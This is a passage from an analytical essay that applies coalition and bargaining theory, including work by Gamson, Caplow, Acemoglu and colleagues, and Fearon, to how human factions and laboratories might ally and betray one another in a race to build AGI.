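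Factions that look ahead might also stop bidding. C could reason that if it leaves B to get 60 from A, B will then win A over and C will end up with nothing. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler built a theory on this idea in 1964, which they called the bargaining set. A member of an alliance can demand more by threatening to leave, but the threat fails if its partner can match the offer to the outsider without losing any of its own share. Suppose B has 60 and C has 40. C threatens to join A, giving A 55 and keeping 45. To match this, B would have to give A at least 55, which would leave B with at most 45, so B must give C more. If they have 50 each and C threatens to join A with an offer of 45, B can make A the same offer and keep 55. Neither can then press the other for more, and the alliance settles at an even split.

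Von Neumann and Morgenstern had reached the same division by a different method. Their solution to this game is a set of three deals, one for each pair of factions, in which the pair splits the prize evenly. No two factions would both gain by moving from one of these deals to another. Under any other division, at least two factions have less than 50 and would gain by switching to an even split with each other. These theories predict how the two winners will share the prize, but not which factions they will be.

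Shenoy offers another way to make a prediction when the core is empty. If the number of possible outcomes is finite, there is always at least one group of outcomes that the players never leave once they enter it, although they may circle inside it forever. If the three deals in the table were the only ones on offer, that group would contain all three, and the prediction would be that alliances keep changing.

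### Equal power from unequal strength

A is the strongest faction, but its strength did not help it in the bidding. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a measure of power that explains why. In their measure, factions join an alliance one at a time, and a faction is pivotal if its arrival turns a losing alliance into a winning one. A faction's power is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal.

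Three factions can join an alliance in six orders. In this example, a faction alone always loses and any two together always win, so the second to join is always pivotal. Each faction comes second in two of the six orders, so A, B and C each have one third of the power.

If B and C stay at 4 and 3, A still has one third of the power at any strength between 1 and 7. At exactly 7, B and C can no longer win together, because they hold only half of the total. A is then pivotal in four of the six orders, so its power rises to two thirds, and B and C have one sixth each. Above 7, A can win alone and has all the power.

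The bidding also stops when A reaches 7. Every winning alliance now includes A, so A is what Shenoy calls a veto player. A can make B and C compete until one of them accepts almost nothing, and the only division in the core gives A the whole 100. B and C can still deny A the prize by refusing to deal with it separately. This tactic matters more for states that cannot win the race.

These sudden jumps come from the rule that whoever holds more than half of the strength takes everything. In a contest where extra capability only improves the odds of winning, as in the two-state model of Roussel and colleagues, every improvement would help a faction. An index of this kind would understate the advantage of being ahead there. It also averages over all the alliances that might form, so it cannot predict which one will.

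### The cheapest partner

To predict a particular alliance, a theorist needs another assumption. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that factions build alliances just large enough to win, because an extra member would want a share of the prize without adding anything to it. In the example, this rules out an alliance of all three. Each pair is a minimal winning coalition, meaning it would lose if either member left. If the principle applies to strength as well as membership, the predicted alliance is B and C, whose combined strength of 7 is the smallest that wins.

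Riker knew that factions might misjudge how much strength they need. If A had secretly reached a strength of 8, B and C would lose to it, so they might bring in another faction as a margin of safety, even if they had to share with it.

His principle also assumes that the contest is zero-sum, so the winners can gain only what the losers lose. A risk of catastrophe breaks that assumption. Suppose that if B and C ally against A, they must race, with a 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs each faction D. If all three share equally, there is no race and no danger. B and C then each expect 42.5 − 0.15D from an alliance of two and 33.3 from an alliance of three, so they do better by including A if D is above about 61. In that case the equal split is in the core, because no pair would gain by leaving. Shared danger can therefore end the bidding, but only if the factions agree that the danger is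 large enough and that leaving the alliance would bring it about.

Without such a danger, the choice among pairs depends on how the winners divide the prize. In 1961, the sociologist William Gamson assumed that people expect each member to demand a share in proportion to the resources it brings. This fixes everyone's share of every alliance in advance:

| Alliance | Combined strength | A's share | B's share | C's share |
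|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 5/9 (56%) | 4/9 (44%) | none |
| A and C | 8 | 5/8 (63%) | none | 3/8 (38%) |
| B and C | 7 | none | 4/7 (57%) | 3/7 (43%) |
| All three | 12 | 5/12 (42%) | 4/12 (33%) | 3/12 (25%) |

A would most like to ally with C. But C prefers B, because it would get 3/7 with B and only 3/8 with A. B also prefers C, because it would get 4/7 with C and only 4/9 with A. In Gamson's theory two factions ally only if each is the other's first choice, so B and C unite and A, the strongest faction, gets nothing.

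*Gamson's law and hedonic games* (Le Breton, Ortuño-Ortin and Weber, 2007) restates this as a hedonic game, in which each player cares only about which coalition it belongs to. Once a rule fixes the shares, the factions have nothing left to bargain over, so each ranks the possible alliances.

Shenoy proves that this always produces a stable result when no faction can win alone and none has a veto. Under proportional shares, each member's share grows as the alliance's total strength shrinks, so members of the weakest winning alliance already have the largest shares they could get. Any rival winning alliance would need to recruit at least one of them, because two separate groups cannot both hold more than half the strength. That member would refuse, because its new share would be smaller or at best equal. In the example, A cannot recruit B or C at the proportional rate.

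A can avoid being left out by ignoring the rule. If it offers C an even split instead of demanding 5/8 for itself, C gets 50 instead of 43 and A gets 50 instead of nothing. B can then make a counteroffer, and the bidding restarts. Gamson's prediction therefore holds only if the factions consider proportional shares fair or expect everyone else to insist on them. Political parties that form governments every few years might develop such a custom, but factions competing for the first AGI would have no earlier division of the same prize to copy.

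A would also do better if it were weaker. If its strength were 3.5 instead of 5, the winning alliance with the least combined strength would be A and C, and A would get 54% of the prize. A faction might therefore want to hide its progress from potential partners as well as from enemies.

Even if every faction accepts proportional shares, alliances can change because strengths do. Suppose B and C are allies and a breakthrough raises C's strength from 3 to 5.5. B and C now have a combined strength of 9.5, while A and B would have 9, so B's share would be 42% with C and 44% with A. A also prefers B to C, so C's breakthrough leads A and B to unite against it, even though nobody has quarrelled. AI developers overtake one another often, so an alliance based on current strengths might not last long.

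### When the factions want control

In a 1956 paper that preceded Gamson's, the sociologist Theodore Caplow studied groups of three, which he called triads. He assumed that members want to control one another rather than win a share of a prize. A stronger member can control a weaker one, and two allies can control the third if their combined strength is greater. Each member would rather control two others than one, and one rather than none.

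Applied to strengths of 5, 4 and 3, these assumptions produce a different result from Gamson's:

| Alliance | A controls | B controls | C controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B and C | C | nobody |
| A and C | B and C | nobody | B |
| B and C | nobody | A and C | A |

A would accept either partner because it controls both other factions in any alliance it joins. B prefers C because it controls two factions in an alliance with C but only one in an alliance with A. C controls one faction either way, so it has no reason to prefer A or B. Caplow therefore expected C to ally with one of them, but he wrote that the choice between them "lies outside the scope of our present assumptions". In Gamson's theory, C prefers B because C's share is larger when its partner is weaker.

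Shenoy narrows Caplow's prediction by assuming that the factions start separately and that each of the three pairs is equally likely to form first. An alliance of A and C lasts because C has nothing to gain by leaving, and an alliance of B and C also lasts. An alliance of A and B breaks up because B and C would both gain control by joining forces. B and C therefore end up together two times in three, and A and C one time in three. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumption of equal chances, although people playing a board game with similar strengths did form the pairs in that order of frequency.

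Caplow's eight types of triad show how a growing leader changes from a target into a sought-after partner. Suppose factions B and C have a combined strength of 7. If A's strength is 5, they may unite against it. If A reaches 7, B and C together can only match it, so Caplow predicts that A will ally with one of them. If A reaches 8, it is stronger than both combined and needs no ally. If A's strength instead falls to 3 while B and C have 4 each, A is the weakest faction but is sure of a place in the alliance, because B and C each prefer a partner they could control, and neither could control the other.

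Shenoy warns that his mathematical versions of the two theories don't endorse either one. He shows that both predictions follow from how each theorist measured the value of belonging to an alliance. Applying them to AGI would first require deciding whether the factions want income from the system, which they could share roughly in proportion, or authority over one another, which is closer to Caplow's assumption. Caplow also counts only how many others a faction controls, but C might care a great deal whether its controlling partner is A or B.

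### Allies who can remove each other

Gamson and Caplow both end their analysis once an alliance has won. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analyze what happens next and get the opposite result. They study regimes where no court or constitution protects members of a ruling group from one another. Egorov and Sonin's *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026) still counts palace coups and the breakdown of the supporting coalition among the main internal threats to such regimes.

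In the 2008 model, a group can remove everyone else if it holds more than half of the total strength of the players still in the game. Anyone removed loses all power permanently. The survivors divide the prize under a rule that gives each of them more when the group is smaller, such as shares proportional to strength. No member can commit to sparing the others later. Everyone knows this, so they consider which group will be left at the end before supporting a removal.

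Suppose B and C consider removing A. Together they have 7 of the 12 units of strength, enough to succeed. But B would then have 4 of the remaining 7 and could remove C. C foresees this and refuses. If A and B removed C, A would have 5 of the remaining 9 and could remove B, so B refuses. If A and C removed B, A could remove C, so C refuses. In each case the weaker partner needs the third faction as protection from the stronger one, so all three stay together.

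A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup of its members is able and willing to take it over. In this model, a single faction is always self-enforcing, and a pair of unequal strength never is. The group of three is self-enforcing because any pair that took it over would then fall apart.

Now add a fourth faction, D, with a strength of 10. The total is 22, so an alliance needs more than 11, and D cannot win alone. The possible winners, apart from all four together, are:

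| Alliance | Combined strength | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| D and one other | 13 to 15 | D is stronger than its partner and removes it |
| D and two others | 17 to 19 | D is stronger than both combined and removes them |
| A, B and C | 12 | All three stay together |

A, B and C can safely ally with one another, but not with D. Removing D raises A's proportional share from 23% to 42%, with similar gains for B and C, so the three remove D even though it is twice as strong as A. If D's strength were 13, it would hold more than half of the total and could remove the other three.

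Small differences in strength can change who survives. If C's strength were 4 instead of 3, B and C would be equally strong and neither could remove the other. They could then trust each other, so they would remove A and each get half of the prize. Making betrayal harder can also change who survives. Suppose a group needs 60% of the remaining strength to remove the rest. A has only 56% of the combined strength of A and B, so B would be safe with A. Together they have 75% of the total, which is enough to remove C. A rule that protects weaker partners therefore leads to the removal of the weakest faction, because it lets the two strongest trust each other.

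### Which assumption produces which answer?

The predictions for strengths of 5, 4 and 3 now range from no stable alliance to an alliance of everyone:

| Theory | Who stays together | How they divide the prize | Do allies keep their promises? | How far ahead do they look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Nobody | However they agree | Until a better offer comes | To the next deal |
| Riker | Any pair, or B and C if strength decides | However they agree | Yes | To victory |
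| Gamson | B and C | In proportion to strength | Yes | To victory |
| Caplow | A and C, or B and C | They seek control instead | Yes | To victory |
| Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin | All three | Smaller groups give larger shares | No | To the last removal |

The core is empty because the prize is freely divisible. A faction left out of the alliance can always win over a member by offering it a slightly larger share. Gamson fixes the shares, which rules out such offers, so B and C stay together. If the factions could sign an unbreakable contract, the bidding would also stop, but the first pair to sign would win, and the theory does not predict which pair that would be.

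Comparing Gamson's result with that of Acemoglu and colleagues, using proportional shares in both, shows the effect of binding promises. If B can bind itself to spare C, the two unite, and B gets 57% and C gets 43%. If B cannot, C refuses and all three stay together, so B gets 33% and C gets 25%. B and C both lose because C fears a betrayal, even though it never happens. A benefits from their lack of trust, since its share rises from zero to 42%. B therefore has a strong reason to find a way to bind itself, and A has reason to prevent it.

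Foresight matters as much as trust. If promises are not binding and C fails to look ahead, C helps B remove A, and B then removes C. B ends up with everything, even though it was not the strongest faction. The three-way alliance is therefore safe only if its weaker members understand what would follow A's removal and the factions' strengths do not change. If A expected to grow from 5 to 8, the alliance would protect B and C only until that happened, and their best time to act against A would be before then.

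With AGI, only one faction can hold a decisive strategic advantage, so A cannot give C 60% of it in advance. A can only promise C money, technology or a say in decisions afterwards, and C must judge whether A would keep that promise once nobody could force it to. When the factions are states, a model in which allies freely divide the prize therefore usually relies on an unstated assumption that promises are binding. Acemoglu and colleagues avoid that assumption but make other strong ones. In their model, factions know everyone's exact strength, expect everyone else to reason correctly to the last step, and lose nothing in the fighting when they remove another faction.

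An alliance against a stronger rival is more plausible between two laboratories in one country than between two states, because a court could enforce a contract between the laboratories, at least while the court remains more powerful than they are.

### Do models of AGI contain alliances?

Most of the models in the previous section have only two players, so they cannot represent any of this. The Gan model has three laboratories, but no two of them ally against the third.

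One reason to leave alliances out of a model is that the number of possible groupings grows quickly with the number of factions. Three factions can form five groupings: all separate, all together, or any one of the three pairs against the remaining faction. Four factions can form 15, five can form 52 and six can form 203. A modeller would need to specify what each faction gets in every grouping, as well as the speeds, dangers and timing that already complicate a race between two.

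*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, June 2026) models a limited form of alliance. It allows any number of players, but they can make deals only in pairs. Two laboratories can share computing power, data and technical discoveries that don't conflict, which raises the value of both projects. For example, if the projects are worth 50 and 40 and cooperation raises the total by 20%, the laboratories gain 18, or 9 each.

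Such deals are rare, according to Kapelko, because they are expensive to make. The laboratories have to find out which of their assets fit together, agree on who owns the results, write a contract without giving away secrets, and check that the other side complies. If the process costs 20, a deal that brings in 18 is not worth making. But the paper's formal condition requires only that the cost exceed some fraction of the gain. A cost of 10 could meet that condition and still leave the laboratories 8 to share, so the claim that they will not deal directly depends on costs being higher than the formula requires.

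Kapelko proposes a matchmaker, an independent body that arranges the deals cheaply and charges a fee. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, equal to the harm the deal does to everyone else. Deals between laboratories bring AGI closer and leave less time for safety work. Suppose one deal brings deployment forward by a year, and a year of safety work would have raised the chance that the AGI works as intended by 6 percentage points. If a catastrophe would do 200 units of harm, the deal does 12 units of expected harm. The laboratories pay 12 and keep 6 of the gain between them, and the matchmaker spends the fee on AI safety research.

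If a catastrophe would cost 400, the fee rises to 24. That is more than the deal is worth, so the laboratories would not make the deal and the fund would receive nothing. Kapelko's working hypothesis is that large laboratories would gain far more from cooperation than any reasonable fee, and the main results assume a steady flow of deals. The proposal is therefore strongest when the danger is moderate.

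A laboratory might use the matchmaker once to meet a partner and then deal with it directly to avoid the fee. Kapelko proposes excluding any laboratory caught doing this. With a fee of 12, each laboratory would save at most 6 on one deal but lose its gains from all later ones. The threat works if the laboratories expect many more deals and the matchmaker can detect deals it did not arrange. The threat weakens as AGI approaches, as do the punishments that sustain a pause.

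The aim is to close the "suicide region" described in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which factions deploy AGI despite an expected loss. Kapelko starts from the same formula for the value of going first and proves that a steady flow of fees can eventually close the region, but only if the AGI is very likely to work as intended. If building an AGI costs 10, a catastrophe causes a loss of 400 and the runner-up gets a fifth of the prize, that likelihood must exceed 99%. If the winner takes everything, any remaining danger keeps the region open.

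The scheme also depends on which research the money funds. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, and if such work exceeds a certain share of what is funded, extra deals speed up the race by more than the fund can offset. Kapelko proves that adding more deals cannot then make the scheme work. In a stricter version of the calculation, a very large number of deals is harmful if any of the funded work makes AI more capable.

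These pairs are not coalitions in Riker's or Gamson's sense. After a deal, the two laboratories remain rivals, and either can still win alone. They do not pool their strength to defeat a third. Because a laboratory can make a deal with a new partner without leaving the old one, the bidding that empties the core cannot arise. The matchmaker's threat of exclusion comes closest to coalition politics, since some members might want to keep out a competitor. Kapelko notes that patent pools can fail for this reason, but argues that the matchmaker's open records would expose such an attempt and that the offender would lose later deals.

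Kapelko also considers a direct deal between the American and Chinese government programmes highly unlikely, because export controls and investment reviews would obstruct it. The pairs would form mainly inside one bloc, for instance among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Their common government could enforce a contract between two of them, but it could also forbid the deal or put all the companies into its own programme. A model of that struggle would have to include the government as a player with its own strength and the power to change which promises are binding.

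## When will allies betray each other?

In the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, the coalition of A, B and C is safe only while its members' strengths stay at 5, 4 and 3. But building AGI will change those strengths, and the members know this when they join.

### Promises about future power

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that because war is costly, there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and he asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach it. One of his answers is that they hide information from each other. Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one of them would later have an incentive to break it, typically because it had grown more powerful.

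Suppose allies A and B want a prize worth 100. If they fought over it today, each would have a 50% chance of winning and would lose 10 from the fighting either way, so each would expect 40. Both would do better by splitting the prize evenly and getting 50 each. But A will finish an AGI next year, and would then win 90% of the time. B would then expect nothing from a fight (10% of 100, minus the 10 lost in fighting), so it would have no reason to resist if A kept the whole prize. A can promise today to share the prize evenly, but it will have no reason to keep that promise next year. B therefore attacks now, because it expects 40 from fighting today and nothing if it waits.

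A would gladly make a concession to prevent this. If it gave B 40 today, B would gain nothing by attacking, and A would still end up with 60 instead of the 40 it expects from a fight. But A may have nothing worth 40 to give until the AGI exists. This is why Fearon blames preventive wars on the commitment problem rather than on the growth of one side's power itself. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state to accept it, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

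The damage a fight would do matters too. If a fight reduced each side's payoff by more than 50, B would do better to give in than to attack, even if it expected to get nothing by doing so. Two nuclear powers might well be in that position, which would protect whichever of them was about to pull ahead.

Fearon considers a third explanation for war, that some prizes cannot be divided, but finds it less convincing because rivals can usually make side payments, take turns or draw lots. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that such cases are really commitment problems. For example, A and B cannot split a decisive strategic advantage, but they could toss a coin for it, which would be worth 50 to each and would avoid the losses of a fight. But after the toss, the loser would expect 40 from fighting and nothing from accepting the result.

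Powell also traces Fearon's different kinds of commitment problem to a single mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, and that commitment problems contribute more to this risk than hidden information does. That conclusion depends on the other states seeing the shift coming early enough to act. For example, if AGI is one year away but an ally expects it in ten, the ally will not attack in time.

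### When the AGI outweighs the coalition

The same reasoning can break up the coalition of A, B and C. Suppose holding the AGI adds 10 to a faction's strength (this is an illustration, not a published result). The total strength rises from 12 to 22, so a faction with more than 11 can remove the others.

| Who holds the AGI | Holder's strength | The other two combined |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 7 |
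| B | 14 | 8 |
| C | 13 | 9 |

Even C, the weakest faction, could overrule both of its partners if it held AGI. The coalition had been stable because any two factions that removed the third would then have fallen out with each other, but a faction that holds AGI needs no partner.

The coalition may not even last until the AGI is ready. Suppose the joint laboratory is in A's territory. B would like to remove A before the work is finished, and it needs C's help. C used to refuse because it was safe in the group of three and would be at B's mercy once A was gone. But the AGI will soon allow A to remove C. C now loses whether it helps B or not, so a small payment in advance might be enough to win it over.

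A weaker AGI would do less damage. If it added 5 instead of 10, A would have 10 against the others' 7 and B would have 9 against 8, but C would have only 8 against 9, so C could host the AGI without being able to overrule the others. A and B together could still remove C, but B would refuse because A would remove B next. The safest host is therefore the weakest member, provided the AGI adds no more than 6. Above that, any host would dominate the other two, and an AGI that conferred a decisive strategic advantage would add far more than 6.

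### Repeated dealings

The grim trigger that can hold rivals to a pause can also hold allies to their promises, if neither ever cooperates again after one defection. Whether the threat is strong enough depends partly on three payoffs:

- R, the reward, is what each gets per round while both cooperate.
- T, the temptation, is what a faction gets in the round in which it defects against a partner that is still cooperating.
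- P, the punishment, is what each gets per round once both defect.

A faction's discount factor, written δ, is the weight it gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Cooperating forever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Defecting now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good as defection if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

This is a standard textbook result. If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so the allies can sustain cooperation if each values the next round at least half as much as the current one. If T rises to 20, the threshold rises to 17/19, or about 0.89.

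The threshold is harder to reach if the game might end. If payoffs stop when the game ends, a faction should multiply its discount factor by the chance that there will be another round. When T is 5, a patient faction with a discount factor of 0.95 will keep cooperating unless the game has more than a 47% chance of ending each round. When T is 20, it will defect once that chance exceeds about 6%.

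AGI shifts both numbers in favor of betrayal. It makes a successful betrayal more valuable, and its arrival ends the game the allies have been playing. An alliance that survived years of small temptations could therefore fail as AGI drew near, even if its members were as patient as ever and had never cheated each other.

The formula also assumes that the betrayed partner survives to punish the betrayer. If a betrayal eliminates the partner, patience can make betrayal more attractive. Suppose two allies split an income of 8 per round equally, but each spends 1 per round guarding against the other, so each keeps 3. If they fought, each would have a half chance of getting the full 8 in every later round, with nobody to guard against. That is worth 4 per round on average, a gain of 1, but the fight would leave each of them 10 worse off than another peaceful round. The future gains are worth 4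 at a discount factor of 0.8, so peace is better, but they are worth 19 at 0.95, which makes fighting better. McBride and Skaperdas studied this effect experimentally in 2009. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) explain in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* that defeating a rival today removes the potential for future conflict, so fighting becomes more likely as the future becomes more important.

A faction that says it cares about the very long run is not necessarily a safer partner, because concern for the future makes a faction value both a good reputation and permanent control more.

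### The puzzle of why alliances form

Besides betrayal after victory, economists find other problems in alliances. One is free-riding, in which each ally would like the others to do most of the work of defeating the enemy. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described this in 1966, and later researchers analyzed it together with the fight over the spoils.

Game theorists usually model the struggle as a contest in which each player spends effort it cannot recover, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose three equally strong players compete for a prize of 450. The figures below come from the theory in *Fight Alone or Together?* (Ke, 2013) and *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), and assume that the two allies contribute equally.

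| Arrangement | Effort by the pair | Effort by the third player | Pair's chance of winning | Expected gain per ally | Expected gain of the third player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone fights alone | 200 | 100 | 67% | 50 | 50 |
| Allies split the prize evenly | 50 | 100 | 33% | 50 | 200 |
| Allies fight over the prize | 18 | 72 | 20% | 13.5 | 288 |

An ally bears the full burden of each unit of effort it adds but gets only half of the extra prize, so the pair's total effort falls from 200 to 50. Each ally saves just enough effort to end up as well off as if it had fought alone, while the outsider's gain quadruples.

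If the winning allies then have to fight each other, each spends 112.5 for a half chance at 450. Beating the outsider is therefore worth only 112.5 to each of them, so they put even less effort into it. On these assumptions, nobody should want an ally. Kai Konrad called this the paradox of alliance formation.

Real alliances may escape the paradox because the partners' resources are worth more in combination. One AI laboratory might have spare computing power and another better algorithms. In the running example, A, B and C have a simpler reason to look for a partner, since none of them is strong enough to win alone.

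Ke also found that alliances can have a psychological advantage. In her experiment with 216 participants, some players competed individually while others faced a pair who divided the prize, or their chances of getting it, in proportion to effort. Theory predicts that alliances under that rule should not change anyone's behaviour, but players who faced a pair often reduced their effort sharply or gave up. The allies did not put in more effort than individuals, and they put in less when they shared the prize itself. An alliance could therefore benefit its members by discouraging their opponent and reducing everyone's wasted effort, provided the members could agree on how to share the prize and keep to that agreement.

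### What allies do in the laboratory

In *Brothers in arms*, Ke and colleagues tested whether allies behave as the table predicts. Students at the University of Munich played in groups of three, with two allies competing against one opponent for a prize of 450 tokens. Each player could spend up to 250 tokens, and a wheel of fortune picked the winning side. In some sessions winning allies split the prize evenly, and in others they competed for it in a second contest. The experimenters also had pairs of strangers compete for the same prize, to test whether fighting together creates loyalty.

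A 2010 draft reporting an experiment with 240 students found little support for the theory. Over the last six of twelve rounds, each ally spent about 16% of the prize's value and the single opponent spent about 31%, so the two allies together spent about as much as their opponent instead of half as much. Allies who knew they would have to fight over the prize spent about as much as those who would share it. When allies did fight each other, they fought about as hard as strangers.

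The published article reports stronger effects than the draft. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), allies together spent only half as much as their opponent, and even less when they expected a fight over the prize. After winning, they fought each other harder than strangers did. The draft compared former allies with a single session of 24 strangers, so it could easily have missed a difference. The change between versions is a reason to be cautious about the size of these effects, but a shared victory did not make allies gentler with each other in either version.

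These players had no choice about whether to fight over the prize. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke and colleagues let each victorious ally choose whether to split the prize or fight for all of it. The allies split it if both chose to, but if only one chose to fight, there was a 90% chance of a fight. The 282 participants played 24 rounds with changing partners.

Splitting the prize evenly gave each ally 225. Theory predicts that in a fight each would spend 112.5 and expect a net gain of 112.5, so allies interested only in money should never have chosen to fight. The table shows how often they fought anyway.

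| Terms of a peaceful split | Winning alliances that ended in a fight |
|---|---|
| Even shares | 24.0% |
| Even shares, after private statements of intent | 27.5% |
| Even shares, after public statements of intent | 25.4% |
| 70% for one ally, 30% for the other | 54.5% |

The players who fought spent an average of 165 tokens each, leaving them with an expected gain of about 60. Even the disadvantaged ally in the last row would have received 135 by accepting its 30%. Many players were apparently willing to lose money to avoid getting less than their partner. The allies were equally strong and chance alone determined who was offered the larger share, so the experiment does not show how people would react if the larger share went to a partner that was stronger or had contributed more.

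Players who had spent more than their partner against the common enemy were more likely to choose a fight, by about one percentage point for every 10 extra tokens. Free-riding can therefore lead the ally that contributed more to betray its partner. Expecting betrayal also weakened the alliance in advance, since allies who knew that any split would be unequal spent about 17 tokens less on defeating the outsider.

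When players had to state publicly whether they would split the prize or fight, 89% said they would split it, but fights were about as common as when nobody made a statement. Only threats seemed to carry much information. When a player announced that it intended to fight, its partner spent about 31 fewer tokens against the common enemy.

Students playing for a few euros with changing partners are a poor model for governments or companies. The experiments are most useful as a test of the assumption that allies will share peacefully whenever that is in their best interest. About a quarter of these alliances did not share peacefully, even though the game was simple, the shares were equal and everybody knew the rules.

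### How often do states honour alliances?

In real wars, states honoured their alliance commitments about 75% of the time, according to Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) and *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003). Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) found a rate of only 50% for 1816 to 2003. Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, also describes the rates in recent studies as low.

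Part of the difference comes from the data. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann updated the earlier records, extended the period they covered, and found that reliability differed sharply between earlier and later years. An average over two centuries therefore depends heavily on which years it includes, and neither figure is a constant that applies to alliances today.

Both figures also leave out alliances that no war tested. Nieman and Gibler argue that states in peaceful surroundings rarely have to call on their allies, so their alliances are rarely broken. Democracies can look like more reliable partners for this reason alone. Enemies may distort the record in the opposite direction, because a state looking for a victim has reason to choose one whose allies it expects to stay out of the war. The alliances that wars test would then be less reliable than the rest.

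The larger problem with applying these studies to AGI is that they mostly concern whether a state helps its ally during a war. A coalition that wants to share AGI must also hold together after it succeeds, when a partner that helped throughout the race could still seize the technology for itself. Germany and the Soviet Union cooperated in 1939 to invade and divide Poland, and less than two years later Germany attacked the Soviet Union.

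### Can allies make betrayal harder?

Since promises alone are weak, allies might try to make betrayal impossible or not worthwhile. One approach is joint physical control. A, B and C could build the AGI in a shared facility and require three keys to run it, so that no faction could add the AGI's 10 units of strength to its own. But the AGI is partly software, which a member could copy, and the people who built it would know how to build another. Requiring all three keys would also let any member block the AGI's use and demand a larger share. Requiring only two would prevent this, but two members could then use the AGI against the third.

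Allies can also exchange hostages, which today would more likely be assets than people. Each might build some of its data centres in the other's territory, where the host could seize them after a betrayal. This lowers T, the payoff from defecting. In the earlier example with T at 20, suppose the chance that the game ends is 20% per round. A faction with a discount factor of 0.95 will then cooperate only if T is below about 9.3, so each side must stand to lose assets worth about 11. A large enough hostage may be hard to find. A faction that expected permanent control of the world might accept the loss of every data centre it had abroad, and it might soon be able to take them back. The host would also be tempted to seize the assets even if its partner had not betrayed it.

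Staged transfers make each shift in power smaller. In *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, Benson and Smith (2021) ask why new alliances rarely provoke preventive wars, even though they can shift the balance of power against a common enemy. They show that the allies can offer the enemy concessions to make up for what it expects to lose, but only if they limit the alliance's power or how quickly they build it up.

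Partners inside an alliance could use the same method. In the first example, A's chance of winning a fight was about to jump from 50% to 90%, so A would have had to pay B 40 at once. If A's chance instead rose in four steps of 10 percentage points, each step would lower B's expected gain from fighting by 10. A could pay B 10 before each step, perhaps out of income from its latest AI systems, so B would never gain by attacking.

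This plan could fail for two reasons. First, if AI systems began to improve themselves, as the dominance doctrine predicts, the last steps might come too quickly for A to pay for them. Second, A might be able to confiscate B's money after the final step, so B would want transfers that preserve its strength, such as copies of each new system and the computing power to run them. A would then be giving up much of the lead it had hoped to gain.

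Profit sharing is the simplest remedy and the one with the most experimental support. The Max Planck Society concludes that allies should agree on how to divide the spoils before the conflict begins. Equal shares halved the rate of fighting compared with a 70/30 split, and shares in proportion to effort would remove the incentive to free-ride. But as Ke notes, a proportional rule is difficult or even impossible to apply when partners cannot easily monitor each other's effort, and two AI laboratories might never agree on whose idea made the difference. An agreement about profits also doesn't settle who controls the system that earns them, so partners would have less desire to betray each other but could still do so.

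All these arrangements would be more secure if an outsider could enforce them, as a court can for two companies. But an enforcer would have to be stronger if one party held an AGI. In the running example, A has a strength of 15 once it holds the AGI, and B and C have 7 between them. A fourth party would need more than 8 to outweigh A with help from B and C, which would make it much stronger than any of the three had been before the AGI. If it then took the AGI, it would have more than 18 against the other three's combined 12.

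## How does secret information change what factions do?

A, B and C could work out who would betray whom because each knew the others' exact strengths. Real factions have to guess, because laboratories have unreleased systems, governments classify their programmes, and no faction can check what a rival would do with an AGI. Game theorists use the term "private information" for anything that one faction knows and the others do not.

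### Progress, aims and intelligence

Whether a faction should hide its progress depends on what the others would do if they knew about it. A leader may want to display its lead so that rivals give up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) gives the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as examples. But a demonstration also proves that the technology is possible, which may attract competitors. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme in closed cities that most maps left out.

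A faction has reason to display an advantage that rivals cannot quickly copy or counter, such as an enormous data centre, and to hide one that they can, such as a trick that halves the computing power needed to train a model. It can also choose who sees an advantage. A laboratory might let its own government test an unreleased system while its competitors see only the public one.

A faction that wants sole control of AGI has good reason to hide that aim, since few would help it. A faction that intends to share control would like everyone to know, but it can't prove this just by promising, because a would-be dictator would make the same promise. Plotters inside a company or government have to tell the people they need about their aim while hiding it from everyone else. If each person they approach has a 10% chance of reporting them, a plot that needs seven recruits stays secret less than half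 the time (0.9⁷ is about 48%).

A faction may also know a secret that a rival thinks is safe. It usually gains by keeping quiet, because the rival would close the leak if it found out, but it might tell a third party. Suppose C is about to ally with B because, under proportional shares, B is the weaker partner. A's spies then discover that B's strength has secretly risen from 4 to 6. If A tells C and C believes it, C's expected share in an alliance with B drops from 43% to 33%, and C changes sides because it would get 38% with A. However, C has reason to doubt A, because it knows A would make the same claim if B's strength were still 4.

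### What an offer gives away

Factions can learn about each other even when nobody talks. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is secretly ahead. A faction that is ahead has less need of a partner, so A believes that B would offer an alliance with probability 0.2 if it were ahead and 0.8 if it were behind. In 100 such situations, A would expect:

| | B offers an alliance | B stays silent | Total |
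|---|---|---|---|
| **B is ahead** | 6 | 24 | 30 |
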